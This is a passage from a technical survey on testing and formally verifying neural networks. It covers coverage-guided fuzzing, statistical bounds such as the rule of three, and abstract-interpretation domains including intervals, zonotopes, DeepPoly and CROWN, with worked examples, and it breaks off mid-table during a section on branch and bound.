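Raising coverage makes the network's predictions less evenly spread across classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others. One experiment started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were "8", the digit that initially had the highest coverage.

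The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with $\lambda = 0$ to 53% with $\lambda = 1$ and 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Adding any second goal would probably cause some of this fall, because the optimiser would focus less on the first. The experiment is good evidence against maximising neuron coverage, but a fuzzer uses coverage differently, to decide which inputs to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not go as far as calling coverage useless.

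In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a fuzzer's choice to keep inputs that raise coverage. They mutated training images with DeepHunter's transformations, separated the misclassified results by whether they raised coverage, and retrained networks on each group. The networks retrained on coverage-raising images were not significantly better on any of eleven quality measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

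This work replicated and extended *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), which had found that networks did not steadily improve as the coverage of their training data rose. Both studies also found that gradient attacks were more effective than coverage-guided fuzzing at causing failures.

Fuzzing is still worth using because it and PGD find different failures. Retraining networks on the inputs from one method did not protect them against the other. PGD-based retraining did not repair the fuzzer's failures even when Yang and colleagues restricted the fuzzer, DeepHunter, to changes such as brightness and noise. The difference therefore doesn't seem to arise only because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images while PGD only changes pixel values. Coverage may not be the reason fuzzing finds these extra failures, however.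 *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from a search already aimed at adversarial inputs.

### Measuring whole layers

One response was to design better criteria. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that a neuron is the wrong unit because the neurons in a layer work together, and that an on/off threshold discards most of the information in their outputs. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. For a layer with $m$ neurons,

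$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)$ is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test set, or the variance if $i = j$. The total is the sum over all layers.

For the hidden layer of the two-input network, NLC starts at 0 because a single seed has no spread. Adding the input (0.7, 0.1) changes the activations from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.6) and raises NLC to 0.0625. A fuzzer guided by NLC would therefore keep this input, even though neuron coverage was already complete, and the input is a step towards a violation. Yuan and colleagues report that fuzzing with NLC exposes more varied errors and produces more natural inputs.

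*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates NLC as a measure of testing and finds serious flaws. One is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues proposed updating NLC only when it increases, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests have the values 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the fuzzer ignores the other two tests and reports an NLC of 100. If 5 and −5 come first, it keeps all four and reports 62.5. On real networks, shuffling the same test set changed NLC by as much as 10.42%. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so NLC mostly describes that layer, although it is meant to describe all of them.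 NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question the usual way of judging a coverage criterion, which is to check whether coverage rises with the share of adversarial inputs. Coverage need not rise this way even under a good criterion, because a test set made up entirely of rare cases may expose many faults and still have low coverage. This objection also applies to Chen and colleagues' experiment, but not to the retraining results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend planting known faults in networks and measuring whether a criterion leads to tests that expose them. They accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding a test generator.

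On this evidence, testers should not use a coverage percentage to judge a fuzzing run or decide when to stop it, even where coverage helps guide the search.

### Inputs that are no longer valid

A long list of failures can also mislead if the inputs make no sense. Yan and colleagues found that coverage-guided methods usually make larger, more visible changes to inputs than gradient attacks do. They compare the changed inputs to ones that violate a program's preconditions, the conditions its documentation requires callers to meet. A crash on such an input reveals little about the program's quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer, even though no driver could choose an angle from a white image.

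When the tester has a written property, the property's input region determines which inputs are valid. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer tests only inputs in this region, so each violation it reports is a real counterexample. But the region can be unreasonable. In MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within a radius of 0.5 of every possible image. To be robust at that radius, a network would have to classify the same grey image as both a 3 and an 8. A violation of this property would show only that the radius was too large.

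Without a property, testers need some other measure of validity. The simplest is distance from the original, such as the largest change to any pixel. This takes little compute, but it rejects harmless changes such as moving the whole picture one pixel to the left, which can alter many pixels a lot. Structural similarity, which Yang and colleagues include among their measures, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is meant to better match what people notice.

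Harel-Canada and colleagues used two measures from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if a separate classifier confidently recognises each image and the set as a whole contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that such a classifier extracts from the generated images with those from real ones. For a single feature with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the distance is

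$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

and the full version extends this to many features at once. In two of their test suites, coverage of 29% and 33% went with distances of 0.10 and 2.96, and the second suite looked clearly less natural. Both measures describe a whole set of images, so they can warn a tester that a run has drifted away from realistic inputs but can't identify which images to discard. For that, someone usually has to look at them.

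Sentences are harder still, because a small edit can reverse the meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, for example, changes the correct answer for a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. In safeNLP, one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network's input is 30 numbers representing a sentence. A fuzzer can easily stay inside a box around those numbers, but most points in the box don't correspond to any possible sentence.

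### What a clean run shows

Suppose that a run finds no violations at all. If the tests are independent random samples, the tester can put a number on what this shows. Let $p$ be the probability that one random input violates the property. All $n$ tests then pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this probability smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean run, so the largest plausible $p$ satisfies

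$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent tests find no violation, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true probability is higher than $3/n$, $n$ tests will all pass less than about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the property has a 95% chance of being true.

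The property "$y \le 1.99$" fails on about 0.25% of the input square, so 100 random tests all pass with probability $0.9975^{100} \approx 0.78$. The rule then gives a bound of 3% on the failure rate, which is correct but far too loose to reveal the problem. With 1,200 samples, the bound would drop to 0.25%, and the chance of missing every violation would be only about 5%.

A tester needs three million clean samples to show that fewer than one input in a million violates a property, and no number of samples brings the bound on the violation rate to zero.

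It also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. A network might fail on one in a million uniformly random inputs but on one in a hundred of the inputs it receives in use, if those inputs cluster near the failures.

This makes a large difference in high dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST images favors the correct class by 10 points on some image. Each of the 784 pixels changes this lead by one point per unit of brightness, some upwards and some downwards. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, moving every pixel in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 78.4 points, which changes the classification. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. A random input therefore violates the property with a probability of about three in ten billion, and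 a tester would need about ten billion random samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation. PGD would find one in a single full-sized step.

### Why the rule fails for a fuzzer

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes each new input from an earlier one, so its inputs aren't independent samples. Suppose a fuzzer starts from (−0.5, 0.1) on the two-input network and changes each value by at most 0.1. Every mutated input lies in the left triangle, where both ReLUs are off and $y = 0$. None of them adds coverage, so the fuzzer discards them all and returns to the same seed. A million tests of "$y \le 1.5$" would pass, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of three in a million on the violation probability, even though about one input in seven violates the property.

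Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, has studied how to estimate the residual risk of a fuzzing campaign, meaning the probability that the next input will expose a fault although none has so far. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), he treats the fuzzer as a biologist sampling animals, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. The question of how much remains undiscovered then has a classical answer, the Good-Turing estimate. If $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ samples, the probability that the next sample belongs to a new species is about

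$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because a sample picked at random from the $n$ would be new relative to the others exactly if its species occurs once in the whole collection, and the chance of picking such a sample is $f_1/n$. If 10,000 random tests include 12 behaviours that occurred only once, the next test has about a 0.12% chance of showing a new behaviour. If every fault also counts as new behaviour, the residual risk can't be larger than the chance of new behaviour, so an estimate of that chance is also an approximate upper limit on the risk.

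For neural networks, the estimate depends on what the tester counts as a species. Suppose the species on the two-input network are the four on/off patterns, plus one for violations of "$y \le 1.99$". After 100 random tests without a violation, each pattern has occurred about 25 times. No species has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although 0.25% of inputs violate the property. If the tester instead divided the behaviours into 100 equally likely species, about 37 would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be about 37%. The rule of three gives 3% in either case, so it is the better choice for random tests of a single property.

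Neither method accounts for a fuzzer that becomes more likely to find a given fault as its seed corpus grows. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), call this problem adaptive bias. It means that earlier tests make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. They found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who trusts them might stop a campaign orders of magnitude too early. They propose estimators that correct for this bias, but these are designed for conventional programs, where the fuzzer records which code has run.

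To get both a good search and an upper bound on the failure rate, a tester can run the fuzzer first. If it finds nothing, the tester draws a fresh set of independent samples, with the distribution and sample size fixed in advance, and applies the rule of three to those samples alone.

### Answering "safe" from samples

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das that competed in VNN-COMP 2026, reports some properties as proved after a search. It treats the network as a black box. It first evaluates the network at the points of a Sobol sequence, which fill the input region more evenly than random points. If none of these points violates the property, the tool selects the inputs with the most extreme outputs and improves them with two optimisers. One moves a swarm of candidates through the region, and the other climbs from a single point. The tool also searches for violations around the resulting optima.

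SobolBox then takes the lowest and highest outputs it has found as bounds on the network's output. If no output within these bounds would violate the property, it reports the property as proved ("unsat"). But the true maximum may be higher than the highest output found. If a search of the two-input network had reached only 1.98, these bounds would appear to prove the false claim "$y \le 1.99$".

SobolBox's optimisers would probably reach 2 on such a simple network. A narrow peak is a more serious problem. A network with only three ReLUs can output zero everywhere except at a tall spike one millionth as wide as the input range. If the sampled points all miss the spike, an optimiser starting from them has no slope to follow.

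Das describes the tool's "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", without quantifying the confidence. The rule of three can't be used to quantify it, because neither Sobol points nor the optimisers' steps are independent random samples. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that finished fifth, includes a sampling method with a more definite guarantee. The method uses conformal prediction, which in its simplest form takes the largest of $n$ random outputs as a limit. The output for another random input from the same distribution then exceeds this limit with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 1% for 100 samples. The NNV team states that this guarantee is only probabilistic.

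SobolBox finished 12th of 13 tools. Because the competition penalises incorrect results heavily, guessing "unsat" raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The score still doesn't fully measure how often such answers are wrong, because the organisers generally don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a violation only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample, so a false "unsat" can go unpenalised if no other tool finds the violation.

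## Bounding every possible output with abstract interpretation

SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs and can miss them, so its output bounds may be too narrow. Abstract interpretation avoids this problem by computing bounds that contain every possible output, though they may be wider than necessary.

### The computation and why it is sound

The analysis has three steps:

1. Describe the input region in an abstract domain, which is a fixed kind of set description, such as a box.
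2. Push the description through the network one layer at a time. Each layer has a rule that turns a description of its possible inputs into a description that contains all its possible outputs.
3. Compare the final description with the property. If every output in it meets the condition, the property is proved. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

A layer rule may add values that the layer cannot produce, which makes the result an over-approximation, but it must not lose any value that the layer can produce. To state this exactly, let $a$ be a description and $\gamma(a)$ the set of points it describes. A rule $F_i$ for layer $f_i$ is sound if

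$$f_i(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(F_i(a)) \quad \text{for every description } a.$$

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, use this definition, and it takes only a few lines to get from sound layer rules to a sound verdict. Let $a_0$ describe the input region $\varphi$, so that $\varphi \subseteq \gamma(a_0)$, and let $a_i = F_i(a_{i-1})$. If all the values that can enter layer $i$ lie in $\gamma(a_{i-1})$, then all the values that can leave it lie in $\gamma(a_i)$, because $F_i$ is sound. The condition holds for the first layer, so it holds for every later one, and after $L$ layers

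$$f(\varphi) \subseteq \gamma(a_L).$$

If $\gamma(a_L)$ lies inside the set $\psi$ of acceptable outputs, then so does $f(\varphi)$, which is the property to be proved. Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a factorial program correct by establishing a fact about each instruction and then combining the facts.

If $\gamma(a_L)$ contains an unacceptable output, the network may still never produce it, because that output may be one of the extra values that the rules added. A rule that always returned "any number" would be sound but useless, since soundness does not require precision. Abstract domains differ in how many extra values they add and how much computation they need.

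### Intervals

The simplest domain keeps one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. Researchers call it the interval domain, the Box domain or interval bound propagation. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the rule splits the weights $W$ into the positive ones, $W^+$, and the negative ones, $W^-$. If the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the new bounds are

$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

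A negative weight swaps the bounds because the largest product then comes from the smallest input. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval $[l, u]$ gives the output bounds $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

In the two-input network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in [−1, 1], so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in [−2, 2]. The two ReLU outputs then lie in [0, 2], which bounds their sum $y$ to [0, 4], although the true range of $y$ is [0, 2].

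The output could reach 4 only if both ReLUs output 2 at once. But the ReLU on $h_1$ outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the ReLU on $h_2$ only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), which describes a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, gives a simpler example. If $x$ lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in [−2, 2], although the difference is always zero.

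The error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the next computes the sum and the difference of these two values. The second layer undoes the first and returns $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the interval bounds have doubled in width. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds would be 1,024 times their original width.

Intervals need only about as much computation as running the network twice, once for each end. They also work for almost any operation, including multiplying two uncertain values, as attention layers do.

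### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids the $x - x$ problem by recording where each neuron's uncertainty comes from. It describes every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i g_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1.$$

The analysis represents each value in the network as $c + \sum_i g_i \varepsilon_i$, where each symbol $\varepsilon_i$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$ and is unrelated to the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The value therefore ranges over $c \pm \sum_i |g_i|$. Each input gets its own symbol, so an input with bounds $l$ and $u$ becomes $\frac{l+u}{2} + \frac{u-l}{2}\varepsilon_i$. Neurons that depend on the same input share its symbol, which lets equal terms cancel. For example, if $x$ has bounds $-1$ and $1$, then $x - x$ becomes $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_1 = 0$.

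The analysis handles affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus constants, exactly. It multiplies the centres by the weight matrix $W$ and adds the bias $b$, then multiplies the coefficients by $W$. A ReLU whose input is never negative leaves the expression unchanged, and a ReLU whose input is never positive replaces it with zero.

The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, whose input can be either negative or positive within the region. The standard rule comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, developed from AI2. If the input $\hat{x}$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output is

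$$\hat{y} = \lambda \hat{x} + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}.$$

This encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda$, and the new noise symbol covers the gap between them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues prove that this slope gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. For the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions, they use the smaller of the curve's slopes at $l$ and $u$.

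On the two-input network, $x_1 = \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon_2$, so $h_1 = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and $h_2 = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. Both lie in [−2, 2], so $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5. The ReLU outputs are

$$0.5(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2) + 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_3 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) + 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_4,$$

and their sum is

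$$\hat{y} = 1 + \varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3 + 0.5\varepsilon_4.$$

The terms with $\varepsilon_2$ cancel, and $y$ lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval domain's 4, but the lower bound is looser than its 0. The lower bound is negative, although a sum of two ReLUs can't be, because the lower of the two parallel lines goes below zero when the ReLU's input does.

For an unstable ReLU, AI2 instead cuts the zonotope where the ReLU's input is zero, applies the correct linear function to each piece and encloses both results in a new zonotope. DeepZ's formula replaced this method because enclosing the two results was slow and imprecise.

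An affine layer has to process the coefficients of every noise symbol, so the analysis takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per symbol. An MNIST image starts with 784 symbols if every pixel can vary, and each unstable ReLU adds another. PyRAT can merge symbols to limit their number, which keeps the result sound but makes it less precise.

### Linear bounds with back-substitution

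DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced soon after DeepZ, gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons. It also stores an ordinary interval for each neuron. For an affine layer, both linear bounds are just the layer's own formula. For an unstable ReLU with input $h$ between $l$ and $u$, they are

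$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u(h - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper bound is the straight line from the curve's left end, $(l, 0)$, to its right end, $(u, u)$, and the ReLU never rises above this line. The lower bound is valid because $\alpha h$ is at most 0 when $h$ is negative and at most $h$ when $h$ is positive.

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1, whichever of the two leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 0 if $u \le -l$ and 1 otherwise. This area is never larger than that of DeepZ's parallelogram. For an input between −3 and 1, for example, the area is 2, compared with 3 for DeepZ.

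The two-input network forms the first part of the example with which Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain their method. Its ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so

$$0 \le \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \le 0.5h + 1.$$

Inserting the intervals for the two ReLU outputs into $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ would give [0, 4] again. Back-substitution inserts the linear bounds instead and continues until only the network's inputs remain:

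$$y \;\le\; (0.5h_1 + 1) + (0.5h_2 + 1) \;=\; 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The lower bounds add up to 0, so $y$ lies in [0, 3]. When a neuron has a negative weight, we use its lower bound to calculate an upper bound, because multiplying an interval by a negative number swaps its bounds.

DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per ReLU, although both $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge h$ are true. Keeping both would give $y$ four lower bounds: 0, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$. A sum of $p$ unstable ReLUs would have $2^p$ lower bounds.

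CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses the same kind of backward calculation. Once the bound is a linear function $w \cdot x + c$ of the inputs, its maximum over a box with centre $x^0$ and radius $\varepsilon$ has a simple formula:

$$w \cdot x^0 + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| + c.$$

For the bound $x_1 + 2$ on a box with centre (0, 0) and radius 1, this gives $0 + 1 + 2 = 3$. CROWN also handles sigmoid, tanh and arctan. Zhang and colleagues report that it certified a robustness radius for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Letting the upper and lower lines have different slopes increased the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that requires them to be parallel.

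If the network has $L$ layers with at most $n$ neurons each, back-substitution for one neuron takes time proportional to $n^2 L$, about as long as one run of the network. Identifying the unstable ReLUs requires bounds for every hidden neuron, so the full analysis takes about as long as running the network once per neuron. The calculations for neurons in the same layer are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel.

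### Choosing better slopes

The smallest area at each ReLU does not always lead to the tightest bounds on the output. Suppose a network computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - 0.5h_1,$$

which is possible if a shortcut carries $h_1$ past the ReLU. The true range of $z$ is [0, 1]. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound is $z \ge -0.5h_1$, which can be as low as −1. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $z \ge 0.5h_1$, which can also be −1. The zonotope does better here: $0.5h_1$ cancels and leaves $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_3$, exactly the true range.

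A different $\alpha$ fixes the problem. In general, $z \ge (\alpha - 0.5)h_1$, whose minimum is $-2|\alpha - 0.5|$. As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 0.5, the bound rises steadily from −1 to the true minimum of 0.

The method α-CROWN automates this search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes of all unstable ReLUs as adjustable numbers and improve them by gradient steps. If $\underline{L}(x, \alpha)$ is the linear lower bound for a given choice of slopes, the aim is to find

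$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \min_{x \in \varphi} \; \underline{L}(x, \alpha).$$

Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the search can stop as soon as the bound is tight enough to prove the property, even if better slopes exist. Each gradient step requires calculating the bounds again, so α-CROWN takes several times as much computation as CROWN.

Linear programming is a more traditional way to get tight bounds from the same ReLU constraints. If the bounds on the hidden neurons are fixed, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives exactly the same answer as linear programming. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can get tighter bounds than the linear program because it can also adjust the slopes to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds, which are fixed in the linear program.

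None of this tightens the upper bound on $y$, which stays at 3. The calculation $y \le x_1 + 2$ uses only the ReLUs' upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### Constraints on several neurons

The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets, which combine a zonotope with linear constraints on its noise symbols. The constraints can express both $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge h$, but finding a neuron's exact range then requires linear programming. On the two-input network, these constraints would raise the zonotope's lower bound from −1 to 0 and leave its upper bound at 3.

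The upper bound does not improve because the constraints still treat each ReLU separately. At the input (1, 0), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1, and so are the true ReLU outputs, but the upper line allows each output to be 1.5. Even the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU, a triangle, includes this point, so no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can prove "$y \le 2.5$".

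Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs at once. Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be large, the constraint

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) \le 0.5(h_1 + h_2) + 1$$

holds on the whole input square. It gives $y \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, which is the true maximum and proves "$y \le 2.5$". kPoly adds such constraints to DeepPoly, and the verifier MN-BaB combines them with splitting. They are expensive to compute, so tools apply them to small groups of neurons.

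### "Unknown" does not mean "unsafe"

Four properties of the two-input network show how the verdict depends on the domain:

| Property | Really | Intervals, [0, 4] | Zonotope, [−1, 3] | Linear bounds, [0, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y \le 3.5$ | true | unknown | proved | proved |
| $y \ge -0.5$ | true | proved | unknown | proved |
| $y \le 2.5$ | true | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| $y \le 1.5$ | false | unknown | unknown | unknown |

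The last two rows have the same verdicts, although one property is true and the other false. A tester who gets "unknown" learns only that this domain was too coarse to prove the property. The tester could then try a tighter domain, search for a counterexample, or split the region into smaller cases.

The first two rows show that neither intervals nor zonotopes are better for every property. Running both and keeping the tighter bound on each side gives [0, 3], which is sound because the true outputs lie in both ranges.

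Comparing two outputs requires bounding their difference, because bounding each output separately can be too imprecise. Suppose a zonotope analysis ends with $\hat{y}_0 = 3\varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1 - 2$ and $\hat{y}_1 = \varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1$, and the property is $y_0 \le y_1$. Separately, the outputs lie in [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], which overlap, so the verdict would be "unknown". The difference $\hat{y}_0 - \hat{y}_1$ is $2\varepsilon_0 - 2$, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. Lemesle and colleagues, who give this example, make PyRAT add a final layer that computes such differences. Local robustness also requires bounding differences, since the correct class must score higher than each of the others.

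### The founding experiments

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) credits AI2 with the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. Gehr and colleagues' AI2 paper cites an earlier method based on abstraction, but that method succeeded on a network with only six neurons. AI2 handled convolutional image classifiers with up to 53,000 neurons.

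The AI2 experiments tested robustness to brightening, where every pixel with a value of at least $1 - \delta$ could independently increase to at most 1. Ten images and six values of $\delta$, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties for each network. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, intervals proved 11 properties and zonotopes proved 43, so intervals returned "unknown" for at least 32 true properties. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, intervals proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35.

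Gehr and colleagues also tried general polyhedra, which can describe any convex shape with flat sides, but these took several days on the smallest networks. Using a set of up to 64 zonotopes instead of one was more practical. On an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, this version proved 57 of the 60 properties, while Reluplex proved three with a one-hour limit per property. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex proved none but found counterexamples to some, which AI2 cannot do.

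These properties were fairly easy to prove, because most pixels in an MNIST image are black and stay fixed throughout the region. Another experiment used an even smaller region, a straight line from the image in the direction of a one-step gradient attack. AI2 proved an ordinary network robust up to an average distance of 0.026 along this line, and a network trained against PGD up to 0.209. The training helped, but the line is a tiny part of the box that local robustness usually covers.

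DeepZ and DeepPoly moved on to that full box. Singh, Gehr and colleagues compared them on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the network misclassified:

| Network | Hidden neurons | $\varepsilon$ | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
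| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |

Part of DeepPoly's advantage builds up from layer to layer. Tighter bounds in one layer leave fewer unstable ReLUs in the next, so the analysis has fewer places to lose precision.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues state that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but the row with 79% and 78% contradicts this, and DeepZ also did slightly better on some smaller convolutional networks. In all of these cases, the networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds during training to make a network easier to verify. This may have favoured DeepZ. DeepPoly was also slower on the convolutional networks, taking 61 seconds per image at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, compared with 7 for DeepZ.

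DeepZ verified 97% of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, in 133 seconds on average, because the network had been trained with DiffAI. DeepPoly verified the same percentage in 400 seconds. Both tools could prove far less on ordinary networks with a few thousand neurons, even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what these methods can verify unless one also knows how the network was trained.

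### What current tools use

Current verifiers still use these domains but combine them with other techniques. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024. The verifier runs α-CROWN first and splits the problem into cases only if the bounds are too loose.

PyRAT, which came second in 2024, offers a choice of domains. It always runs intervals, since they cost little, and intersects them with the results of any other domain the tester selects. The options include zonotopes, a version of DeepPoly's linear bounds and two extensions of zonotopes:

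- Constrained zonotopes add the inequalities $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge h$ for each unstable ReLU, much like star sets. Instead of calling a linear-programming solver, PyRAT gives each inequality an adjustable multiplier and improves the multipliers by gradient steps. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so this search can stop early too.
- Hybrid zonotopes also have noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. They represent every ReLU exactly and would give [0, 2] for the two-input network. But reading off the bounds means solving an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and so far this works only for small networks.

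PyRAT also rewrites some layers before the analysis. Max-pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers, keep only the largest value in each small patch. PyRAT rewrites each maximum using the identity $\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$, so it can reuse its rules for ReLU. It tries random inputs and adversarial attacks before computing any bounds, because an over-approximation rarely shows that a property is false. It also has a slower mode that widens the bounds to allow for rounding errors.

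An "unknown" verdict can still be useful when designing a system. Airbus used PyRAT on networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance task, where a large look-up table already defines the correct advice. The resulting system uses the neural network in situations where PyRAT has verified it and the look-up table everywhere else.

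## Splitting undecided cases and combining search with proof

Linear bounds put the output of the two-input network between 0 and 3, so they cannot prove "$y \le 2.5$", although the true maximum is 2. Branch and bound settles such properties by dividing the problem into smaller cases, where the bounds are usually tighter. The algorithm keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats four steps:

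1. Take a case from the list and compute bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds prove the property for this case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input at which the bound is worst. If the output breaks the condition, stop and report a violation.
4. If the output meets the condition, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds on the whole input region.

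Step 3 can refute a property before any splitting. The upper bound $y \le x_1 + 2$ is highest where $x_1 = 1$, for example at (1, 0), where the bound is 3 and the network outputs 2. This output violates "$y \le 1.5$", so that property is refuted. It satisfies "$y \le 2.5$", but the bound is too high to prove that property, so the algorithm has to split.

### Splitting on neurons or on inputs

One way to split is to pick an unstable ReLU and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a linear function, so the analysis no longer has to approximate it. Splitting on $h_1$ and then on $h_2$ settles the example:

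| Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no split | $x_1 + 2 \le 3$ | undecided |
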